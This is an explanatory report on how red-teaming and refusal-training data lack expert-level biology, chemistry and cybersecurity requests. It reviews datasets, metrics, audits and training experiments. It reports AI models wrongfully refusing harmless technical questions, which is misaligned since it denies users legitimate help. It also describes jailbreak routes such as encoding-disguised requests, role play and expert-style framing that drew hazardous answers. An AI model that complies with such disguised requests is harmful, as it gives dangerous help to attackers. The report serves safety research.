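# Thin coverage of expert-level biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in refusal training data

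## What refusal training data contains and what it is meant to teach

A language model that has only learned to continue text from the internet will continue almost anything, including a request for help with a crime. Before companies offer such a model to the public, they put it through refusal training, which uses example requests and preferred responses to teach the model which requests to decline. Many of the examples come from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output, either to find its faults or to collect training data.

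Few of the people who build refusal training data are biologists, chemists or security engineers. Does a shortage of realistic specialist requests lead a model to refuse ordinary technical questions and to answer dangerous ones phrased in specialist language? If so, what should the people who build the data collect, and how should they train a model on it?

### One request, from worker to model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the pipeline at Anthropic. For example, a crowdworker, someone paid to do small tasks online, might ask for help planning a bank robbery. The model returns two answers, one that sketches a plan and one that declines. The worker marks the more harmful answer, the conversation continues from it, and the worker tries again.

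Marking the worse answer let workers push a model further into bad behaviour, and the data still show which answer was less harmful. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), who reported on Anthropic's crowdworker data collection in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, left "harmful" undefined and relied on each worker's own judgement.

Developers then train a second network, the preference model, on these pairs. It takes a request with an answer and puts out a single number, which is higher for answers that people are likelier to prefer. The gap between two scores gives a predicted probability:

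P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 0.5. If the refusal scores 1.5 and the robbery plan scores −0.5, the gap is 2 and the formula gives 0.88, so a worker would be expected to prefer the refusal about 88 times in 100.

In the last step the assistant writes fresh answers to stored requests and the preference model scores each one. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward is

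r = s − λD

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the price of moving. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001, which is a very light penalty.

The preference model assigns these rewards without any worker looking at the answers. Bai and colleagues did not expect its scores to match people's judgments on conversations quite different from those the crowdworkers had produced. About 137,000 of the stored requests came from the crowdworkers' conversations, and a language model wrote another 369,000 after seeing roughly ten human-written examples at a time. The first workers' choice of requests therefore affects every later stage.

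Training only on comparisons of harm would reward a model for declining everything. To counter this, Bai and colleagues also had workers ask for ordinary help and pick the more helpful answer. The core dataset held 44,000 of these comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming. Even so, many of their earlier models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their explanation was that "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a red-team request and is easier to learn than being useful. Because workers picked the worse answer each time in red-teaming, the data also showed little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness requests partly solved the problem.

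*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harm with labels from a language model, which judged each pair of answers against written principles. The method still needed a set of harmful requests to start from.

### Supervised examples

Developers can also use a simpler method that doesn't need a preference model. They write the refusal they want, or have a model write it, pair it with a harmful request, and train the assistant to reproduce it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) describes training on harmful requests paired with refusals as widely adopted in industry.

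In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests from Anthropic's 2022 data, each followed by a refusal that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written. Training raises the probability of every written response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Refusals made up less than 5% of the examples, yet two of the models then declined more than 90% of harmful test requests, and the third declined about 75%. The models also declined more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

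*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes two parts that a written refusal can have, a stock statement of refusal and a reason for it. Most of what developers want the model to learn is in the reason. One of the paper's examples compares "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Both use the verb "shoot", so the model has to use the meaning of each question to decide which to decline. Developers want the model to make this judgment correctly even for requests that aren't in the training data.

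Developers can also move that boundary. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it had trained the model to use a more conservative setting, covering a broader range of dual-use risks, for users flagged as potentially high risk. Harmful requests also no longer always call for an outright refusal. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* states that the aim is to refuse or "safely respond".

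### Refusals by the model and blocks by a provider filter

A user who gets no answer may have been refused by the model, which applied what it learned in refusal training, or blocked by a provider filter, a separate classifier that the company runs around the model to screen requests and answers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on biological research tasks, calls the first a model refusal and the second an API refusal, after the programming interface through which software reaches the model. If the filter blocks a request before the model responds, the result doesn't show how the model would have responded.

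Developers who use Claude through that interface can usually tell the two apart by the stop reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when a safety classifier blocks a request, the developer receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The block can come before any output or partway through an answer. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that an answer the model finishes by itself has the stop reason "end_turn". A refusal in the model's own words would normally have that stop reason too.

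Filters also make mistakes, and Anthropic warns that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-science work can trigger those two categories. Some of this is deliberate. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, so the classifiers would still block some benign or borderline uses.

The difference between a refusal by the model and a block by the filter matters to anyone tracing a refusal back to the training data. Adding expert-written requests to refusal training changes the model but not the filter, unless the company retrains the filter too. Wintermute and colleagues count the two separately. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a refusal test for biology, and *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test built on protein-design tasks, count either one as a refusal. Pooled counts describe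 what a user experiences well enough, but they are weak evidence about what refusal training taught the model.

### Textbook-level, dual-use and expert-framed requests

A textbook-level question covers standard teaching material, and its answer gives no meaningful help to an attacker. Marshall and colleagues include such questions about risky topics and call them "close-to-boundary". These questions concern benign, high-level or commonly known facts, and a model should never refuse them.

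The answer to a dual-use request could be used for legitimate work or serious harm. An expert-framed request uses a practitioner's vocabulary, detail and working context, whatever its purpose. The examples below are all harmless as written. Wintermute and colleagues adapted the expert-framed biology request from published work resembling antivenom research.

| Field | Textbook-level | Dual-use | Expert-framed |
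|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | How does a virus enter a cell? | How do laboratories measure the amount of live virus in a sample? (Vaccine makers need this, and so would someone growing a pathogen.) | Design 20 peptides that bind a given cobra toxin, and grade them by stability and ease of production in bacteria. |
| Chemistry | Why should nobody mix bleach with ammonia? | Can software predict how toxic a new compound will be? (A drug company would discard the toxic ones, and a poisoner would keep them.) | The yield of a routine drug-synthesis step fell when we moved from a flask to a pilot reactor. Here are the temperature log and impurity profile. What should we check first? |
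| Cybersecurity | What is a buffer overflow? | Which machines on this network run outdated software? (An administrator would patch them, and an intruder would start there.) | Write a detection rule for repeated failed logins that ignores our backup service account. |

A request can be both expert-framed and dual-use, because the first label describes how someone asks and the second describes how the answer could be used. For example, a virologist's question about measuring live virus that specifies the cell line and dilution series fits both labels. Professional wording also doesn't prove that the person asking is a well-meaning expert, since an attacker can have training or imitate it.

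### Two errors and one index

A wrongful refusal, or over-refusal, occurs when a model declines a request that it should answer under the governing policy. A missed hazard occurs when it answers a request that it should decline under that policy. Both definitions refer to a policy because technical facts alone don't determine which requests a model should answer. Marshall and colleagues, for example, want models to refuse requests from the general public about a middle band of dual-use biology but answer them for researchers with verified access, meaning looser restrictions for users whose identity and professional purpose have been checked. The same answer would then be correct for a verified researcher but a missed hazard for a member of the public.

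The discrimination index (Youden's J in statistics) measures both errors at once. It is the refusal rate on requests the model should decline minus the refusal rate on requests it should answer. If a model refuses 60 of 100 hazardous requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones, its index is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. A negative score means that the model refuses harmless requests more often than hazardous ones.

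A refusal rate alone shows little of this. The example model refuses 40% of the 200 requests. A model that refused 40 of the 100 hazardous requests and 40 of the 100 harmless ones would have the same refusal rate but an index of 0. One that refused 80 hazardous requests and no harmless ones would also have that rate, but an index of 0.80. The rate also changes with the mix of requests. With 900 harmless requests and 100 hazardous ones, the example model would refuse 24% of them, down from 40%.

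The same is true of real models. In the tests by Weidener and colleagues, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, at 94.6%. It refused 95.3% of requests in the riskiest tier and 91.5% in the benign one, so its index was about 0.04. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% of requests overall, but it refused 81.7% of the riskiest and only 3.0% of the benign ones, so its index was 0.79.

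The index alone doesn't show how often a model refuses legitimate requests. A model that refuses 100% of hazardous requests and 60% of legitimate ones also scores 0.40, so a tester should report both rates beside the index. The index is also imprecise in small tests. With 100 requests of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around 0.40 runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.52.

The choice of requests matters at least as much. If the hazardous requests are long and technical and the harmless ones are short and plain, a model could get a high index by refusing whatever looks technical. Weidener and colleagues guard against this with matched sets of requests that are alike in task and wording and differ only in hazard or stated purpose. Each set contains three versions of the same protein-design task, one targeting an ordinary human protein, one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one a protein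 from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin.

But even the riskiest requests in those sets have a legitimate research setting. The index counts every refusal of them as correct, including many that would be wrong under a policy that lets researchers do such work. Weidener and colleagues therefore built a separate group of 15 requests with an openly harmful purpose and no defensive or medical framing. A well-calibrated model should refuse these at least 95% of the time.

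## Why generalist red-teamers seldom write expert-level requests, and how to check a dataset for them

Ganguli and colleagues described in unusual detail how Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the kind of requests that refusal training starts from, including what the workers earned and which instructions they saw. Their account is the best place to start in explaining why such collections contain few requests that a specialist might have written.

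### How the crowdworkers worked

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States carried out 38,961 attacks, or red-teaming conversations. Anthropic found 307 of the workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. They were generalist red-teamers, meaning Anthropic hired them without regard to scientific or security expertise. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so their knowledge and habits largely determined what the dataset contains.

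Anthropic instructed workers to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave them a short list of example topics but left the choice open. It wanted them to be creative, keep to one topic per conversation and avoid obvious profanity. It also encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk, to protect them from distress.

Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. At two sets an hour, a worker spent about six minutes on each conversation and earned $15 to $19 an hour. A worker who spent half an hour on each conversation, say to work out a realistic laboratory problem, would have earned $3.00 to $3.80 an hour.

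Some workers used templates. They asked for a term starting with a given letter that insults a given group, then changed the letter and the group and asked again. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to the pay, since Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing more tasks.

### What they asked about

Reviewers from Upwork labelled 1,000 of the attacks by topic. The five most common labels were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying and harassment. Writing a request on these topics requires no technical training.

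Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models were trained partly on Python programs. They thought such attacks might have appeared if more domain experts had used the interface, or if the instructions had mentioned code.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a later Google DeepMind study of how to direct red-teamers, points the same way. It sorted conversations from several sources into 20 clusters by similarity of meaning. Only 1 of 3,767 sampled Anthropic attacks fell into the cluster for software and image analysis, compared with 426 (13%) of 3,165 conversations that users of a real AI system had flagged because it behaved badly. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's 2022 models worked only with text and the flagged conversations were not necessarily attacks. Still, people who used a model for their own purposes brought it far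 more software problems than the red-teamers did.

Chemistry did come up in the same sample, where 348 Anthropic attacks (9%) fell into a cluster about drugs, explosives and how to make or use them. But a topic label would group a teenager's request about explosives with an industrial chemist's. Neither study rated how much skill the requests showed, so the number of expert-framed requests in the dataset is unknown.

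### Whether workers could judge the answers

After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated each of the 1,000 labelled attacks on the same scale. To measure how far the ratings agreed, Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of raters and P_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The worker and the three reviewers reached only 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised this to 0.49, and leaving out the worker's own rating raised it to 0.55. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers agreed in about 78% of cases.

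Some workers asked for instructions for making explosives or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues doubted that these workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the answers. The researchers also asked workers to rate how actionable the answers were, but the ratings gave no clear signal.

Any misjudgment goes directly into the preference model's training data. A worker who knows no chemistry might choose the longer or more confident answer even if its instructions would fail.

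### Possible causes of the shortage

Ganguli and colleagues did not vary the workforce, the pay or the instructions one at a time, so it is uncertain how much each one contributed.

The simplest explanation is that generalist red-teamers lack expert knowledge. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, 12 had a graduate or professional degree in any field. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether those 12 wrote many or few of the attacks. Still, it is fairly safe to infer that few of the workers could write like a practising virologist or security engineer.

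Red-teamers with different interests seem to write different requests. Weidinger and colleagues included conversations from a red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Of 3,883 sampled conversations, 476 fell into a cluster about passwords and account security, compared with 9 in Anthropic's sample. The participants' backgrounds could explain the difference, but so could the tasks at the event.

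Ganguli and colleagues connected the templates they observed with payment per task. The idea that this payment also discouraged slow, technical requests is an inference. An auditor could check it with the published data, which identify the attacks by Upwork workers. These workers earned $20 an hour however many conversations they finished, so the auditor could compare their attacks with those of workers paid per task. However, only 17 people worked through Upwork, so any difference might come from a few individuals.

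There is better evidence about the effect of instructions. Weidinger and colleagues argue that open-ended tasks draw red-teamers towards familiar or easy weaknesses, and that rewarding quick finds makes this more likely. In their project, they told each red-teamer which rule of a safety policy to attack, and some of the rules were about medicine. Medical and wellness topics then made up 14% of their sampled conversations, compared with 4% of Anthropic's. So a developer can direct generalists to a subject, but instructions do not make them experts in it. Weidinger and colleagues used medical professionals to judge the conversations about medical rules.

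It is less clear that workers avoided technical topics because they could not check the answers. Doubts about their judgment are documented, but the 348 attacks on drugs and explosives suggest that many workers asked anyway. Their difficulty checking answers is more likely to have damaged the labels than the choice of topics.

Limits on what people may safely write down or publish affect specialists more than crowdworkers. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic, high-risk requests with expert answers, and warned that publishing one could create serious security risks. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used only unclassified, public material for *SoSBench*, a set of 3,000 harmful requests across six scientific fields, and planned to give the full dataset only to verified researchers.

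Legal limits, such as confidentiality agreements or export controls, could also stop specialists from describing real work in a request, but this is an inference.

These limits mean public datasets may be more generic than private ones, so an audit of public data can't show what a company trains on privately. They don't explain the 2022 collection, because its workers chose their own topics and Anthropic published the results after removing personal information.

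### The researchers who build datasets

The shortage of expertise extends beyond crowdworkers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. One had worked with biologists on drug discovery, but none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

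One participant said that machines can't reliably judge answers about making poison gas and that professionals need to check them. Another said that a model may answer a dangerous question with inaccurate or fictional instructions, which leaves the researcher unsure whether to count the answer as harmful. A third belonged to a laboratory that lost access to OpenAI's models after its red-teaming broke the terms of use, so a company's rules can also limit this work.

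Ten of the 22 participants used existing datasets. Some had little else available when they started, and others wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers. They usually kept the original categories of harm too. One participant examined BeaverTails, a popular collection of harmful questions, and found that most of its harmful actions were rewordings of the same few.

Only three of the interview participants worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about what large companies do in private. The researchers also left out people whose datasets dealt with security exploits or code generation, so the findings apply better to biology and chemistry than to cybersecurity.

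### Whether later datasets inherited the gap

Several later datasets start from the crowdworkers' requests. *Constitutional AI* used 42,496 human-written requests from the same collection. A language model, shown a few examples at a time, then wrote another 140,335, or 77% of the total. No new people contributed requests. A model could draw on technical knowledge that the crowdworkers lacked, but examples with little specialist content do not prompt it to do so.

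*ALERT* (Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) shows how a dataset can lack expert-level requests even when every category looks full. The team took the first message of each crowdworker attack, removed the harmless ones and sorted the rest into 32 categories of risk, including chemical weapons, biological weapons and cybercrime. This left about 10,000 requests, with only a few in some categories. To bring each category up to at least 100, they filled in templates such as "tell me how to" followed by an illegal activity, and had a language model reword the results. A count by category would then show no shortage, even though rewording a template adds no expertise. The team also paired the requests with safe and unsafe answers so that developers could train models on them.

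The same requests can also appear in several datasets. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), an IBM paper on models that detect harmful text, some of the requests in BeaverTails came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and another dataset, SafeRLHF, includes requests from BeaverTails. A developer who combines all three may believe that they cover the risks independently, even though many of the requests have the same origin.

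*Statutory AI* (2026), which trains models to follow legal norms, used a similarly narrow red-teaming dataset. Five themes cover about 80% of it: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, fraudulent abuse of a vulnerable person, violence, and fraud.

Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, because sets of harmful requests from other teams have similar faults. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that two popular sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, overuse openly alarming wording that real bad actors rarely use. Jiang and colleagues judged that AdvBench and a third set, StrongREJECT, contain few questions on biology or chemistry, and that these need only basic knowledge.

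Jiang and colleagues tried to raise the level of expertise in their own dataset. They took hazardous substances and concepts from official regulations and looked up less familiar names for them, such as chemical formulas and trade names. They then put these terms into request templates, some from AdvBench, and used a language model to vary the requests.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used as a judge, rated 57% of the finished requests as needing graduate-level or professional knowledge to answer, but only 10% as needing professional knowledge to understand. Replacing a common name with a formula makes a request harder to recognise, but it doesn't add the working context of an expert-framed request.

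### The Safety Gap Toolkit's questions

Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, needed technical requests to measure how much more dangerous an open-weight model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. Anyone can download and modify such a model. They found that AdvBench and StrongREJECT concentrate on generic dangers such as common crimes. Whether a model helps with those is weak evidence of whether it would help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks.

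They therefore made a new set of 283 questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. A DeepSeek model, rather than specialists, listed topics and subtopics and then wrote harmful questions for each subtopic. The team removed the questions that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated as safe. To limit the danger, they published the questions without answers.

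The new set corrects the choice of subjects but may not correct the lack of expertise. The filter could even make that lack worse, because Llama Guard keeps only the questions it classifies as dangerous and could drop an expert-framed request whose danger only a specialist would notice.

Without expert answers, the team also could not directly check whether a model's help was accurate. Instead, they multiplied how often the model answers the dangerous questions by how often it is right on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. For example, a model that answers 80% of the dangerous questions and gets 70% of the test questions right would score 0.56. This score is only a proxy, since a model could do well on the test and still give poor practical instructions.

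### How to audit a dataset

A developer can estimate how many expert-level requests a dataset contains by having specialists read a random sample of the whole dataset. Sampling only from the results of a keyword search for dangerous terms would miss expert-level requests that contain no alarming words.

The 1,000 labelled attacks in Anthropic's data are not a representative sample of the whole dataset. The dataset covers 12 models, but half of the labelled attacks were on one model and half on another. Those two models had received 17,739 and 3,081 attacks, so an attack on the second was almost six times as likely to be sampled. An auditor who wants one figure for the whole dataset should sample attacks on all 12 models in proportion to the number each received, or weight the results.

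At least two subject-matter experts, people with professional or doctoral-level training in the field, should then read each technical request without knowing who wrote it. They should rate three things separately:

- **Skill:** how much training the request suggests its writer has.
- **Detail:** whether it specifies things such as equipment, software versions or earlier results.
- **Practicality:** whether a practitioner might really need the answer, and could use it.

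The same request can get very different ratings. It can be full of technical terms and still ask for something no working chemist would want.

Jiang and colleagues offer a scale that auditors could adapt to rate the skill behind a request. At the lowest level, a request names the hazard in plain language. At the middle level, it uses technical terms, formulas or codes. At the highest, a reader needs professional knowledge to recognise the key concepts. Jiang and colleagues had a language model apply the scale, but an audit should use specialists because its purpose is to find what generalists and existing classifiers overlook.

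The raters should also record whether each request should be answered or refused under the governing policy. Refusal training needs harmless expert-framed requests as well as hazardous ones, and a dataset could be short of either. To test the raters, the auditor can mix in harmless requests from known specialists and count how many the raters recognise.

The auditor then counts the requests by field and level. The table below shows invented results for a sample of 1,000. For each field, the last column gives the largest share of expert-level requests that is consistent with finding none, at 95% confidence.

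| Field | General level | Undergraduate level | Expert level | Upper limit on expert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4 | 1 | 0 | 45% |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | 3 | 0 | 18% |
| Chemistry | 31 | 9 | 0 | 7% |
| No technical field | 940 | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Whole sample | 987 | 13 | 0 | 0.3% |

The limits come from a short calculation. If a share p of the dataset is expert-level, the chance of finding none in n random requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

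p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works well when n is larger than about 30. For a sample of 1,000, it gives an upper limit of 0.3%. A dataset of 38,961 attacks could therefore still contain up to about 117 expert-level requests even if the sample had none. Lowering the limit to 0.05%, or about 20 requests, would take a sample of 6,000. At two minutes per request, that is 200 hours of reading for each rater.

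The limit is higher if raters miss some specialist requests. If they recognised only 80% of the planted ones, the auditor should divide 0.3% by 0.8, which gives 0.375%, or about 146 requests.

The biology row shows why one overall sample isn't enough. Five requests are too few to judge the level of the biology in the dataset, because nearly half of it could be expert-level even if none of the five is. But if 5 requests in 1,000 concern biology, the whole dataset probably holds only about 200 such requests, and a biologist could read them all in a day. Finding them is harder. An auditor can have a language model sort every request by subject, with instructions to count doubtful cases as biology, and then check a random sample of the requests it excluded for any biology it missed.

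These limits apply only to the dataset that the auditor sampled. They don't predict what the same hiring process would produce next time, because about 50 people wrote most of Anthropic's attacks and a new project would depend on different people. The published data identify each worker by an anonymous number, so an auditor can check whether any technical requests came from many workers or just one.

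## How missing expert examples can cause both wrongful refusals and missed hazards

People without specialist knowledge tend to name the danger outright when they write harmful requests. The harmless examples in the training data are mostly everyday tasks, which seldom mention toxins or exploits. A model can then separate the two groups by vocabulary alone, without learning what makes an answer dangerous.

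Some training sets leave out the technical fields altogether. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) proposes a way to reduce wrongful refusals. Its safety data cover seven categories, including violent crimes, fake news and illegal weapons, but none is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

### How the shortcut forms

When a developer trains a model to refuse one harmful request, the model also becomes more likely to refuse other requests. The size of this effect depends on how similarly the model processes the requests at that point in training. Lu and colleagues found that this similarity was particularly high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, and that it stayed high throughout training. Even for ordinary requests, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

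Harmless examples bring the probability of refusal back down, but mainly for requests that resemble them. If no harmless example mentions a toxin, little in the training keeps the model from refusing a student's question about toxins. A hazardous request in specialist language resembles few of the harmful examples, so refusal training may do little to make the model refuse it.

The invented numbers below illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose a model learns only one rule, to refuse any request that contains a hazard word.

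| Requests (invented) | Number with a hazard word | Correct response | Errors under the word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful training requests | 950 | Refuse | 50 |
| 1,000 harmless training requests | 20 | Answer | 20 |
| 100 expert-framed hazardous requests | 10 | Refuse | 90 |
| 100 textbook-level questions | 80 | Answer | 80 |

On the training data, the rule correctly classifies 950 harmful and 980 harmless requests, so its accuracy is 1,930 / 2,000 = 96.5%. Its discrimination index is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. A developer who tests the model on more requests from the same collection would get about the same result and see nothing wrong.

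On the specialist requests, the index is 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70. The model refuses 80% of the students' requests and answers 90% of the hazardous requests.

The rule fails on only 70 of 2,000 examples, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn a better one. If the developer added 200 expert-framed hazardous requests and 200 textbook-level questions with the same word frequencies as in the table, the rule would make 410 errors in 2,400 examples, and its accuracy would fall to 83%. Training would then put much more pressure on the model to learn what users are actually requesting.

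The developer needs to add both hazardous requests in specialist language and harmless questions with alarming words. If all the examples in specialist language are hazardous, technical language becomes a sign of danger, and the model may start refusing working scientists. If the developer adds only the harmless questions, the model still has no examples of expert-level hazardous requests.

### Early evidence from 2023

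The example is exaggerated, since real models can use far more than one word, but research from 2023 suggested that it resembled their actual behaviour.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an explanation for missed hazards, which it calls mismatched generalization. A model gains its abilities from pretraining on a huge and varied body of text, but safety training covers a much narrower range. Where the model's abilities extend beyond its safety training, it may follow a harmful request as it would any other.

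To test the idea, Wei and colleagues disguised 32 harmful requests with a text encoding. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 34% of the disguised requests, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the disguised ones, mostly because it couldn't understand them. The researchers concluded that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

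Test results for Anthropic's Claude v1.3 show how narrow training can cause both wrongful refusals and missed hazards. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack in the test. But it also refused a harmless request in the same format, and several other kinds of attack still worked.

Applying this theory to expert-framed requests is an extrapolation, because technical English is much closer to ordinary training requests than an encoding is, so refusals may carry over to it better. Wei and colleagues also proposed a cause of failure that wider coverage would not remove. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict.

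In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied wrongful refusals, which they called exaggerated safety. They wrote 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, then made small edits to produce 200 harmful counterparts. For example, they changed killing a Python process to killing a person. The table shows how often each model refused outright. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message.

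| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions refused | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 0.62 |
| Llama 2, without it | 14% | 97.5% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B, without a safety prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 0.23 |

Röttger and colleagues thought the likely cause was lexical overfitting, meaning the models were too sensitive to particular words. They suggested that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but they could not check this because Meta had not published the data. Training data can't be the only cause, since removing the system prompt in their tests cut Llama 2's refusals from 38% to 14% without retraining.

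XSTest consists of short, everyday questions. It is good evidence that models use word shortcuts, but it doesn't show how they treat specialists.

### What later studies added

Researchers have since looked for the shortcut inside models. A model turns each request into long lists of numbers, called activations, and some patterns in them make a refusal more likely. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) used matched harmful and neutral words to find such a pattern, then measured how strongly each word in the vocabulary pushes a model towards refusal. Adding a single word that pushes the other way can make a refusal less likely. Vocabulary therefore affects refusals by degrees, as the model adds up many small cues.

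The effect of leaving a whole subject out of the training data is less clear. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found that three models of similar size had a general signal for harm as well as separate signals for particular categories of harm. The category signals could also induce refusals, although this effect varied between models. The general signal may lead a model trained to refuse requests about violence, for example, to refuse requests about biological weapons too. If so, a model with no biology in its refusal training would still refuse some hazardous biology requests, but perhaps less reliably than if it had been trained on biology examples.

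Models can also use a request's subject as a shortcut for judging hazard, just as they can use a single word. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, tested small open models on 75 biology requests. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 95% of the requests closest to real hazards, but it also refused 83% of the harmless ones, a difference of only 12 percentage points. In a separate test on a model from Google's Gemma family, internal features associated with refusal were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology requests, even though the model answered them. DeLeeuw suggests that these features may detect biology in general rather than hazard. This was a weekend hackathon project, and DeLeeuw chose the features statistically without confirming what they represent.

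### OpenAI's matched pair

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical information about a pyrotechnics task. One read like an engineering problem, and the other bluntly asked the model to explain how to do it. o3 gave a full, usable answer to the first and refused the second.

The information was equally hazardous in both cases, so the phrasing must have made the difference. But the researchers chose this single pair as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often o3 made this mistake.

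It also doesn't show that a lack of expert examples was the cause. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason about written safety policies before answering, so it was not simply reacting to a list of words. In its reasoning, o3 treated the engineering version as a calculation and the blunt version as a request for weapons instructions. Yuan and colleagues blame training that makes the model judge the user's apparent intent and then either comply fully or refuse.

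OpenAI's earlier policy required models to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, as well as requests that too closely resembled them. The correct label for a training example therefore depended partly on its wording. Even if specialists had written more examples, o3 might have made the same mistake if OpenAI had labelled them under that policy. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training, which rewards helpful answers that stay within safety limits, improved safety on dual-use requests.

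### Experiments that change the training data

To find out what caused a model's errors, researchers need to change the training data and keep everything else the same, because tests of finished models can't show the cause.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) classified 8,650 refusals from public datasets and found none about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. More than half of the refusals came from a general collection of chatbot conversations. The audit therefore confirms that such examples are scarce in public data, but it provides little evidence about dedicated red-teaming collections. It also did not train models on different mixes of refusals, so it provides no evidence about how missing examples affect a model's behavior, although Weidener and colleagues describe it as demonstrating that the mix of refusals in training data correlates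 strongly with how deployed models behave.

Kim and Kim ran a more direct test by tying refusals to single words. They took 256 harmful requests, each associated with one of five words, and trained five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model. In each version's training data, the responses to about 51 requests containing one chosen word began with a stock refusal. All the other responses only explained what was wrong with the request. They then asked every version 50 harmless questions for each word. The table shows the share of questions each version answered.

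| Word in the question | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals tied to this word | Stock refusals tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For all five words, the model answered the fewest questions when its training had tied that word to a refusal. Some effects are small. The drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, is only three questions. Answers to "money" questions fell to 42% even when the refusals were tied to other words, so most of that drop had nothing to do with the word "money". Still, the consistent direction is good evidence that pairing a word with refusals can cause wrongful refusals.

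The repetitive wording of refusals also contributes to wrongful refusals. The model answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions when every training response contained both a stock refusal and a reason, compared with 71% when the responses contained only reasons. It answered 44% when every response began with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave the reason. That opening has nothing to do with safety, so repetition alone seems to cause many of the wrongful refusals. The training requests were identical in each case, so better requests may not fix the problem if the responses remain formulaic.

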